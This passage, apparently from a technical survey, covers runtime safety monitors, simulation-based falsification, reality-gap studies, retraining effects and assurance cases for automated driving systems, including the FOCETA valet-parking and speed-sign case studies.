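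When a proof needs two assumptions to hold, treating them as independent seems cautious if they share a cause of failure, although Ruchkin and colleagues say this is the case where it isn't. If each assumption holds 90% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities gives 81%. A shared cause is dangerous when either assumption is enough, because assuming independence then gives 99% when the true figure is still 90%.

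The tests used two simulated systems. In the first, a "mountain car" too weak to drive straight up a hill had to build up speed on the opposite slope and reach the top within 110 steps. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, and one of its fins jammed in about a third of the runs. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for telling safe cases from unsafe ones and its calibration error, the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safety.

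| Monitor | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: AUROC | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption only | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

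Every combination separated safe from unsafe cases better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors on the same runs, whereas the product lets separate teams develop the monitors. When the researchers sorted the product's estimates into ten ranges, those in the worst range overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely reduced it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as an early warning rather than a final judgement, which seems right given errors this large.

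### Where to put monitors

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) uses a hazard analysis to decide what to monitor and where. The analysis, called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with the losses that must not occur, such as an injury in a collision. It then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses, the control actions that could create those hazards, and the possible causes of each action.

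They applied it to a model of an automatic emergency brake. One unsafe action is to keep the throttle open while the brake is on. The brake controller is supposed to prevent this by sending a status signal to the speed controller. The analysis finds three ways for this to fail, and each gets its own monitor:

| Cause | Property to monitor | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Speed controller ignores the signal | status ≠ 0 → throttle released | speed controller |
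| Signal arrives late | time between messages < limit | network |
| Brake controller does not update the signal | strong deceleration → status ≠ 0 | brake controller |

The researchers then injected faults into the model. When they corrupted the status signal, the car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after 4 seconds it was 1.9 metres from the object ahead instead of the required 2.4. The monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before then. The other two monitors detected nothing, because the messages arrived on time and the speed controller responded correctly to the wrong signal.

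In another test, a simulated attacker flooded the car's network with messages, which delayed the distance readings sent to the brake controller. The network monitor detected the attack first. A monitor at the brake controller detected a problem only later, when the time to collision had fallen below the time needed to stop and the car was still not slowing.

These tests show that a monitor's placement affects whether it detects a fault and how soon. But the researchers injected only faults that their analysis had already identified, so the tests can't show how well the monitors would detect faults that the analysis had missed. The researchers also did not report a false-alarm rate.

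### Shared causes of failure

If a detector leaves a pedestrian off its object list, every monitor that reads the list will miss the pedestrian too. Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make simultaneous failures much more frequent. Suppose two systems each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

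Developers have a strong incentive to assume that redundant systems fail independently, because the assumption greatly reduces the testing they need. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that proving a car's safety by driving alone would take more than a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If two systems fail independently, each can fail about once in 32,000 hours and they will fail together only about once in a billion hours. Testers could also check them separately. The paper argues that sensor errors are close enough to independent. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar to report ones that don't exist. The fog argument is weaker, because software that filters out the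 lidar's false objects could also filter out a real pedestrian whom the camera has missed.

The experimental evidence is limited and not very encouraging. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines neural networks that read three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concludes that independent errors can't be taken for granted even when the networks use different data. The result doesn't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras and radar, but it suggests that developers should measure how often their systems fail together. The paper also considers training networks so that their errors are less correlated.

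Redundant sensors help only if the software processes their data separately. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a car combining camera, radar and lidar data may depend on all three, so mud on the camera could affect the whole system. It recommends separate sensing systems that can each support safe driving alone, such as one that uses only radar and lidar. This is expensive, and if the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it also brakes for the false alarms of both.

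Some faults go undetected even with separate sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay the data before the car combines them, and calibration faults that shift an object's apparent position while every sensor appears to work normally. The car needs dedicated checks for these faults, such as comparing time stamps and monitoring calibration. Separate hardware matters for a different reason, which is that one crash can stop both the monitor and the planner if they share a processor. A stopped monitor can't raise an alarm, so a safer design has the monitor send a regular "all clear" signal and slows the car when that signal stops.

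Attacks are harder to guard against because an attacker can look for weaknesses that the network and the monitor share. If a pattern on someone's clothing hides them from the detector in every image, a monitor that checks the detections for consistency will not raise an alarm. An attacker who knows the car uses a box monitor could search for a pattern that fools the detector while keeping the neuron values inside the box. Tests with attacks aimed only at the network can therefore make a monitor look safer than it is. A radar that triggers the brakes by a simple distance rule would be much harder to fool with the same pattern, because it uses neither the camera nor the network.

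## How do monitors serve simulation-based testing?

In simulation, a monitor checks each run automatically, so engineers can run thousands of tests without watching them. A search program can also use the monitor's STL margin to measure how close each run came to failure. Because simulation supplies the ground truth, engineers can also use it to test the monitors and enforcers themselves.

### Judging runs and guiding the search

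Suppose the car in the car park passes two tests of the rule that it must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian while moving. It comes within 3.2 metres of the pedestrian in one test and 1.4 metres in the other. The margins are 2.2 and 0.4 metres, so the search program should try variations of the second test.

Engineers call this kind of search falsification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding a starting state and an input signal for which the simulated system violates an STL formula. An input such as the throttle can change at any instant, so engineers often reduce it to a few values at evenly spaced times, joined by straight lines. The search is still difficult because the margin combines many minimums and maximums. It can have several low points, and methods that follow its slope downhill may get stuck in one that isn't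 the lowest.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse test to escape such a low point. The search stops once the margin is negative. In the paper's experiments, 55% to 90% of searches found a violation, depending on the formula. The other searches failed even though a violation existed, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove a system is safe.

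The monitor that judges a test can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines the programs that decide whether simulated robots have completed their tasks. Some report successes that did not happen, and others reject real ones. These errors occur when the programs measure the wrong quantity, check too few or too many conditions, or give their verdict too early. A car test that ends when the car first stops also gives its verdict too early, because the car might then roll forward into the pedestrian.

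### Search-based testing, step by step

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, with a method that evolves its tests:

1. Choose a scenario. In one of theirs, a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car.
2. Choose the parameters and a range for each. Here they are the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk.
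3. Define fitness, the score that guides the search, from the safety goal. The researchers used both the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed, because a car that has stopped close to someone is harmless.
4. Run 20 tests spread across the ranges. Select dangerous ones as parents, mix their parameters, change some values at random and run the new tests. Keep the most dangerous tests and repeat.
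5. After three hours, collect every run in which the car was moving less than 1 metre from the pedestrian.

Combining values from two tests can produce a harder test than either original. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car at 8 m/s in one test, and 30 metres ahead of a car at 12 m/s in another. Both cars have 2.5 seconds before they reach the pedestrian. A new test that combines 20 metres with 12 m/s leaves 1.7 seconds.

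*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) gives the usual names for the levels of detail in a scenario. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, an abstract one states it formally, a logical one adds parameter ranges, and a concrete one fixes every value. A hand-written scenario may never create the situation a rule covers, in which case the car passes vacuously. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating the starting scenes and their continuations from the temporal-logic formula.

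Detailed simulators are slow, so Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a faster simulator would give the same verdict as a detailed one. Their method uses the faster simulator when the classifier predicts with high confidence that the verdicts would match. The table compares this method with three alternatives on the pedestrian scenario, with results averaged over six searches. The detailed simulator confirmed all the failures, and the last column shows how many of the distinct groups of failures each method found.

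| Method | Tests | Failures | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Learned model replaces some detailed runs | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| Classifier chooses the simulator | 410 | 247 | 94% |

The third method found twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but they were mostly variations of the same few, so a count of failures can be misleading. The share of failing tests is not a crash rate either, since the search deliberately looks for failures. The fourth method is clearly the best here, though training the classifier took several hours of paired runs. It also misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues repeated a sample of the tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

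### From models to hardware

Engineers usually begin with everything simulated and replace parts with real ones as development proceeds.

| Level | What is real | Errors it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | nothing | flaws in the design |
| Software in the loop | driving software | coding errors |
| Hardware in the loop | software and its computer | late responses, hardware faults |
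| Vehicle in the loop | the moving vehicle | unexpected braking or steering |
| Mixed reality | vehicle and sensors, with virtual objects added to the sensor data | perception errors caused by real light and noise |

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) warns that these labels don't fully specify which parts of a test are simulated, so a test report should list the simulated parts.

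The parts often come from different tools, and co-simulation connects them. AbdElSalam, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *A Digital Twin prototype for traffic sign recognition*, describe the set-up behind FOCETA's speed-sign study. It has four programs:

- Prescan simulates the road, the signs and the camera.
- A module built with BIP, a formal modelling framework, runs a YOLOX network that reads speed signs. It then brakes or accelerates according to the difference between the limit and the car's speed.
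- A controller in the Robot Operating System (ROS) steers the car along its lane.
- Amesim calculates how the car moves, using a model with 15 degrees of freedom.

A central server passes messages between the simulation's programs as simulated Ethernet traffic and keeps them on the same clock. A monitor can join as another program and read the same messages. The common clock matters because a rule such as "slow down within two seconds of detecting the sign" has no clear meaning if the detector's clock differs from the vehicle model's.

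### The speed-sign study

FOCETA's engineers used this set-up to test whether the car obeyed speed limits. They first varied the weather and other imperfections in Prescan. The YOLO detector handled imperfections that covered a small area, but it misread signs when snow or scratches covered a large area.

They then generated DejaVu monitors from the written requirements and checked two properties on traces of up to 4,001 time units:

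- The car always identifies the sign correctly, and its speed never exceeds the current limit.
- When the car detects a new limit, its speed does not exceed that limit by more than a percentage ε for T time units after the detection.

The monitors found violations caused either by a new sign that lowered the limit or by the car's speed oscillating as it settled at a new limit.

The first cause could be a fault in the car or in the rule. A car slowing from 60 to 40 km/h at 3 m/s² needs 1.9 seconds and about 26 metres. If the limit applies from the sign onwards, the detector must read the sign at least 26 metres ahead, and a violation means the car read the sign too late or braked too late. If the limit applies from the moment of detection, as the second property is worded, no car could comply, because at that moment it is still 50% over the new limit. The engineers may have meant that the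 car has T time units to slow down.

The oscillations are easier to interpret, as they show the speed controller overshooting its target. A tolerance ε would allow an overshoot of 1 km/h but not 10 km/h. DejaVu reports only whether a rule holds, so an STL monitor would be more useful for measuring the overshoot.

The requirement to identify signs correctly depends on the ground truth, but the engineers paired two monitors to check it without that data. A local monitor checks whether the YOLO network is working reliably, using methods such as neuron activation patterns. A global DejaVu monitor combines this result with the car's speed and steering. If the steering angle changes by less than ε₁ degrees, the car must stay below the detected speed limit. If it changes by more than ε₂ degrees, the car must stay at least ζ below the limit. For example, with a limit of 40 km/h and a ζ of 10, the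 car must take sharp turns below 30 km/h.

This pairing lets the same rule be used on the road, but it depends heavily on the local monitor. If the network reads a 40 sign as 60 and the local monitor misses the error, the global monitor checks the speed against the wrong limit. FOCETA's engineers demonstrated the pairing but didn't report how often this happened. The rule also sets no speed for steering changes between ε₁ and ε₂ when ε₁ is smaller.

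### Apollo with deliberate errors

In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to the CARLA simulator and to a version of DejaVu extended to do arithmetic. Their monitor checked the distance to the car ahead, the speed limit and the collision rate. Because Apollo is mature software, they inserted errors into its planning code to see whether the monitor would catch them.

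| Scenario | Change | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| I | none | none |
| II | planner reads twice the speed limit | speed limit |
| III | planner ignores close following and permits higher speeds | safe distance |
| IV | as III, and the car ahead brakes suddenly | safe distance, collision rate |
| V | errors from II and III, and the car ahead brakes suddenly | all three |

The monitor reported exactly the violations the researchers expected. In scenario II it counted 227 violations in 120 seconds. Scenarios IV and V each had only one collision but many collision-rate violations, because the monitor checked the rate at every simulation step and kept finding it too high. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how serious they are.

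The study shows that the monitor works for large errors, but it doesn't show that its thresholds are right. The safe distance comes from the formula

*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*₁) − *u*² / (2*b*₂)

where *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the strongest acceleration, *b*₁ is the rear car's weakest braking and *b*₂ is the front car's strongest. With both cars at 30 km/h, the researchers' response time of 0.01 seconds gives a safe distance of just under 9 metres. The half-second delay of the car in the car park would require 22 metres. Their code also uses the maximum braking rate in the third term where the formula needs the maximum acceleration. This adds only about 13 centimetres, so an experiment with such large errors could not reveal it.

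### Testing the monitor and the enforcer

Errors in the code are only one kind of fault that engineers can inject. They can also flip bits in a network's stored weights, as FOCETA's engineers did, or delay messages and delete objects from the detector's output. They know when each fault starts and what the true state of the world is, so they can measure four things:

- the delay between the fault and the alarm
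- the share of dangerous faults that cause no alarm
- the number of alarms in runs without a fault
- whether the enforcer acts in time to keep the property

For example, a tester could delete the pedestrian from the object list 0.5 seconds into the car-park run. A monitor that receives ten images per second and waits for three suspicious ones raises its alarm at 0.7 seconds. The car must brake by 1.0 seconds, so the enforcer has 0.3 seconds left. If it takes longer, the test counts as a failure even though the monitor detected the fault.

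An enforcer needs to be tested with the true positions of objects, to check its logic, and with the real detector, to check whether it still protects people when perception fails. FOCETA's demonstration of a shield for valet parking used true positions, so it tested only the logic. Engineers can also search for simulation runs in which the monitor misses a violation, meaning that the true safety margin is negative but the monitor's estimate stays positive.

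Zheng and colleagues recommend using the failures found in testing to choose what to monitor in operation and to calibrate the alarm thresholds. This is sensible, but a threshold calibrated on simulated images may not suit real ones.

### Do simulated failures recur on real vehicles?

A simulator can mislead in both directions. It creates false confidence if the car passes in simulation and fails in reality, and a false alarm if the reverse happens. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call the probability of the more dangerous error the false clearance risk:

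P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe for a real autonomous vehicle on a test track. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, so the risk of wrongly clearing a case was 6.7%.

A more recent experiment shows larger differences. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs at several levels of simulation. They tested two driving systems, an end-to-end network that used a camera and a modular system that used lidar. On an easy course, neither failed at any level. The table shows how many runs failed in the harder tests.

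| System and course | Real car | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop testing gave the wrong result in three of the four rows, twice by missing real failures. Perception seems to be the main reason. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course, and the average difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated motion was inaccurate too, with left turns about 45% too tight. Using the real vehicle corrected this, but the end-to-end system still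 failed every run with simulated images. These are small samples from a model car, so the failure rates don't apply to road vehicles.

Industry engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) similarly said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. This suggests that simulation results will transfer to the real world better for monitors that check rules about distance and speed than for monitors that read images or neuron values.

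One response is to run each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This filters out failures peculiar to any one simulator, but several simulators can miss the same failure. When Zhan and colleagues tested smart-home lights, all 240 tests passed in the simulator, while a camera in a real home recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case they shared. Such brief failures may not matter for a lamp, but they could for a car, which at 30 m/s travels 15 metres in half a second.

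The remaining option is to repeat a sample of simulated tests on real vehicles and compare the verdicts. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. They call for shared collections of paired simulated and real runs that report both failures seen only in simulation and failures seen only on the real vehicle.

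## How do data from operation change the design?

Engineers use recordings from operation to find where a design falls short, then revise a component, a requirement or the operational design domain. Every revision needs new tests and evidence, because fixing one failure can cause others. The process also depends on a person or system detecting the failure.

### From an alarm to a new version

Continuous engineering is the repetition of design, virtual testing, deployment and operation, with each phase supplying evidence to the next. For the car whose detector loses a pedestrian in mid-lane, one cycle could run as follows:

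1. **Record.** A consistency monitor raises an alarm, and the car saves the seconds before and after it.
2. **Select and label.** Engineers discard false alarms and duplicates, then mark the pedestrian's true position in each picture.
3. **Reproduce.** They rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary it to find the cause, such as a grey coat against a concrete wall.
4. **Revise.** They retrain the detector, require a second sensor, lower the speed limit or exclude badly lit car parks from the domain.
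5. **Test and argue.** They run the old tests and some new ones, and update the assurance case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough for its use.
6. **Release.** The cars receive the new version, sometimes only after a regulator has approved it.

A box monitor stores the neuron values of the old network. Retraining changes those values, so engineers must also rebuild the monitor and recalibrate its thresholds.

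Replaying a recording can test a new detector but not a new version of the whole car. If the new version brakes half a second earlier, the remaining images show the scene from positions the car would no longer reach. Only a simulation that responds to the car's actions can show what would happen next.

### Recording the right seconds

A camera that takes ten uncompressed pictures a second, with 2 million pixels and 3 bytes per pixel, produces 60 megabytes a second, or 1.7 terabytes in eight hours. A car can instead keep the latest minute or so in a buffer that constantly overwrites itself, and save the contents when a trigger condition becomes true. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) distinguishes three types of trigger:

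- **Rule-based** triggers test raw signals, such as whether deceleration exceeds a threshold.
- **Semantic** triggers look for something a person would recognise, such as a wheelchair user in the picture.
- **Error-based** triggers compare expected with observed behaviour. One example is shadow mode, in which a second version of the software runs without controlling the car, and the car records moments when the two versions disagree.

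Any runtime monitor can also trigger data collection. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the trigger conditions and a separate program in the vehicle evaluates them on live signals. The program checks each trigger at its own rate, twice a second in one example. At that rate, it would miss four out of five conditions that last only a tenth of a second.

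*Overtake Detection in Trucks Using CAN Bus Signals* (2025) shows how imprecise triggers can be. Whenever one of five Volvo trucks in normal European operation seemed about to overtake, a trigger saved its signals from 20 seconds before that moment to 45 seconds after. About 31% of the files showed something else. An engineer can discard those files, but cannot examine overtaking manoeuvres that the trigger missed, because no files were saved for them.

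Even infrequent sampling produces a lot of data across a fleet. *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* (2025) describes 24 weeks of driving data with 59 billion points from 121 million trips, recorded at an average of one point every three seconds. At that rate, the whole accident in the car park would fit between two points.

Those data did not identify vehicles, so analysts could not link one trip to another. This protects drivers, but an engineer who suspects that one car's camera is failing needs to compare that car's trips. The protection is also incomplete, because the start and end of a trip can reveal where someone lives. Video also shows passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. The truck researchers discarded their video after use, which limits the intrusion but prevents anyone from checking a doubtful label later. Blurring the people in a picture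 would make it less useful for retraining a pedestrian detector.

### Rules mined from traces

Specification mining learns formulas from recorded traces, which helps when there are too many recordings to study one by one. The simplest method starts from a template with a blank, such as

G (*d* ≥ *c*)

where *d* is the distance to a pedestrian, and finds the largest *c* for which every trace satisfies the formula. If the smallest distances in three runs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 metres, the mined rule is G (*d* ≥ 0.6).

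For a template such as G (near → F[0,*T*] slow), the program looks for the shortest deadline *T* that all traces meet. A trace that meets one deadline also meets any longer one, so the program can repeatedly test the midpoint of the possible range and discard half. Ten tests narrow a range of 8 seconds to less than a hundredth of a second. Other methods take two sets of traces, such as runs with and without a collision, and look for a formula that separates them.

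A mined rule describes what the system did, which may differ from what it should do. It also covers only the recorded runs.

### The valet-parking study

FOCETA's most complete example of the cycle is a simulated car that parks itself. Esen and Liao (2023), two engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, describe it in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*. They start from a scene in which two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer one may hide the other, who then steps into the car's path. The safety goal is that, within its operational design domain, the car never collides with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. The domain includes lanes at least 3 metres wide, no snow or ice, and a top speed of 2.8 m/s (about 10 km/h).

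The engineers divided this goal into requirements for the components:

| Component | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Object detector | report pedestrians within the safety distance, close to their true position and large enough |
| Path planner | keep the planned path at least the safety distance from obstacles |
| Learned controller | stay within a set deviation from the path |
| Emergency brake | brake at 7 m/s² or more if a pedestrian is within the safety distance and a collision is close |
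| Whole system | finish each cycle of sensing, planning and acting within a set time |

The safety distance connects these requirements. At 2.8 m/s, braking at 7 m/s² takes 0.56 metres, and a cycle of a tenth of a second adds 0.28. Suppose the detector and the controller may each be off by 0.3 metres, and a pedestrian walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s during the half second it needs to stop. The safety distance is then

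0.56 + 0.28 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.75 ≈ 2.2 metres

Esen and Liao trained the object detector on synthetic pictures. They then fine-tuned two versions, one for accuracy and one with a penalty for boxes that failed to enclose the whole pedestrian. Both versions made a similar number of accurate predictions, but the second made fewer unsafe ones.

Next, FOCETA's engineers used an algorithm called NSGA-II to search for dangerous variations of the scene. They varied the time of day, the rain and whether each pedestrian was a child, an adult or an elderly person. As in the Autoware Mini tests, the search favoured close encounters at speed. About 30% of the tests it generated were critical, though this is not a crash rate.

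The next weakness appeared when Esen and Liao placed objects missing from the training data, such as animals, in the car park. The detector usually failed to recognise them. To address this, a monitor called FuzzOD uses a separate network to estimate the distance and motion of objects from the camera pictures. It compares these estimates with the detector's output, and fuzzy rules convert the result into a risk level. FuzzOD raised the risk level for the animals and passed it to the shield, which was to stop the car. Another monitor, written in STL, could check that the shield activated after a warning.

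FuzzOD's advantage is that it can detect an object without identifying it. But it uses the same pictures as the detector, so darkness or a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

The engineers proposed collecting pictures with animals and retraining the detector to recognise them. Esen and Liao present this as an option and give no results for a retrained detector. Retraining might not be enough, because the requirements they list for the detector and the brake mention only pedestrians. A missed dog violates neither of them, and the car need not brake for a dog it detects correctly. A full repair would also have to change those requirements and the safety goal.

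Finally, FOCETA's engineers repeated the pedestrian scene and mined the traces for rules. They found that the car never came within 0.5 metres of the first pedestrian, and that it hit the second only if that pedestrian was a child. The collision rule is more useful because it suggests what to investigate. A child may stay hidden behind the first pedestrian for longer, or the detector may be worse at recognising children. Simulating a child with nobody in front would help to distinguish these explanations.

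The engineers suggest using such results to refine or relax the original requirements. Refining them makes sense, for instance by adding a minimum height at which the detector must recognise a person. Relaxing them is riskier because, for example, reducing a required distance from 1 metre to 0.5 would remove the violations from the test report without making the car any safer.

All of this took place in simulation, and the published demonstration of the shield used ground-truth perception instead of the detector's output. Esen and Liao describe how FuzzOD's warning leads the shield to stop the car, but they don't report how often FuzzOD misses an unknown object or causes an unnecessary stop. Although the study is good evidence that the tools can be connected, it only weakly supports the claim that a full cycle makes a car safer.

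### Retraining can undo what worked

Training the detector to recognise animals could make it worse at recognising people. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips are most likely when a classifier has to learn new classes.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining improves driving planners. They continued training two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on recorded traffic, one type of situation after another. They tried four methods: retraining all the weights, training only small added layers, training those layers while replaying stored examples of earlier situations, and restricting changes that could affect what the planner had already learned. The table shows one run of each method. The score, from 0 to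 1, comes from simulations in which the planner controls the car. "Lost" is the number of scenarios, out of 56, that changed from pass to fail, and "gained" is the number that changed from fail to pass.

| Version | PlanTF score | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
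| Added layers | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Added layers, replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Added layers, restricted | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Across all 24 runs, no final version measurably improved on the original. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, all eight versions in the table scored lower than the original, although the best two were close. Six of PlanTF's 12 runs would have passed a release check that only compared planned paths with recorded ones, but all six scored lower when the planner actually drove.

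Averages can also hide negative flips, which are results that change from pass to fail. In 576 comparisons between PlanTF's result just after it had learned a situation and its result after all the updates, 116 changed from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass, so the pass rate hardly changed even though a fifth of the results became worse. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

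Retraining may still help, despite these results. Li and colleagues created their sequence of updates by sorting existing recordings, without a monitor to select failures, and an update aimed at a known weakness might do better. The main test set was also too small to detect modest improvements. The results support keeping old data. Training Diffusion Planner's added layers on all the situations together raised the score from 0.318 to 0.822, which is still no better than the original.

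An update can even harm a component that nobody has changed. In an end-to-end system, the perception network passes on a long list of numbers, and the driving policy has learned what they mean. A retrained perception network may encode the same scene differently. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, insert a small layer that translates the new numbers into the old ones. The simplest version is

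*z*′ = *Az* + *b*

where *z* is the new list, *z*′ is its translation, and *A* and *b* are fitted to pairs of encodings of the same scenes. In their hardest test, which moved from a dataset of real driving to the CARLA simulator, a convolutional version of this layer kept over 91% of the driving score. Adapting the system took 0.91 hours instead of 22. That is a large saving, but the car would still need a full set of driving tests, since the lost 9% could include dangerous cases.

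### When must a new network match the old one?

Some updates should leave the behaviour unchanged, such as when engineers shrink a network to fit a smaller computer. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, part of FOCETA's work, define several ways in which an old network *f* and a new one *f*′ can match:

- **strict equivalence:** *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*) for every input *x*
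- **approximate equivalence:** ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*′(*x*)‖ < ε for every *x*
- **same top class:** both networks rank the same class first for every *x*

If the old network gives three classes the values (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the new one gives them (0.25, 0.6, 0.15), the outputs are not strictly equal. But they have the same top class, and no value differs by more than 0.1.

An engineer can check all inputs at once by encoding both networks as formulas and using a solver to search for an input on which they don't match. If no such input exists, the networks are equivalent; otherwise, the solver can return one as a counterexample.

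Using a solver to check that a changed network still matches the original soon becomes too slow. When Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed two of the 7,960 weights in a digit classifier, the solver reached its 10-minute limit on every approximate criterion. It also timed out on three versions of a lane-keeping controller with only six inputs, even though the check allowed steering to differ by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

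Newer tools work better. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that calculates bounds on the difference between the two networks layer by layer, instead of analysing each network separately. On pruned networks for particle physics, it was typically over 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. The method does not speed up checking whether both networks give the same top class, so the paper proposes a weaker property based on the network's confidence in its classification. This property can be proved over larger parts of the input space, but a confident network can still be wrong.

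Approximate equivalence also lets small differences add up when updates are frequent. If each new controller's steering differs from its predecessor's by less than half a degree, the tenth update could differ from the original by almost 5 degrees. Engineers should therefore also compare each version with the one they originally approved.

A match does not automatically preserve other guarantees either. A proof that the old controller stays within 30 centimetres of its path may fail for a new one that steers slightly differently at every step. Engineers also cannot always reuse parts of the old proof. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that even small changes to the weights can switch neurons on or off, which changes the problem the verifier has to solve.

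The new version of the detector must learn to recognise animals, so it should match the old one on pedestrians but not on animals, where full equivalence would preserve the failure. Engineers have to check this with labelled pictures, since the detector has no complete specification. Equivalence proofs are better suited to small controllers with a few measurable inputs.

### Keeping the assurance case current

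A small change can affect several parts of an assurance case. Suppose a retrained controller in the valet-parking example strays up to 0.5 metres from its path instead of 0.3. The safety distance then grows from 2.2 to 2.4 metres, so tests of the detector up to 2.2 metres are no longer sufficient, even though the detector has not changed.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a way to track what the claims in an assurance case depend on. An assurance case divides its main claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. They link these claims to their assumptions, the monitors that check those assumptions and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence. If a monitor detects a violation, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim must be reassessed. After a change,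 engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence according to cost and importance for safety.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. Whenever an engineer saves a changed property, their tool reruns a model checker and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. The engineer still has to add the links to monitors by hand. They leave reopening claims during operation and handling learned components to future work. FOCETA used an existing framework, the Evidential Tool Bus, to rerun verification tools and update its assurance case when requirements change, for example because the car is going to a country with different rules.

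Automatic updates can also preserve mistakes. One property of the inspection robot is supposed to guarantee that a radiation warning always makes it enter Caution mode. The printed formula is equivalent to

F (warning ∧ caution)

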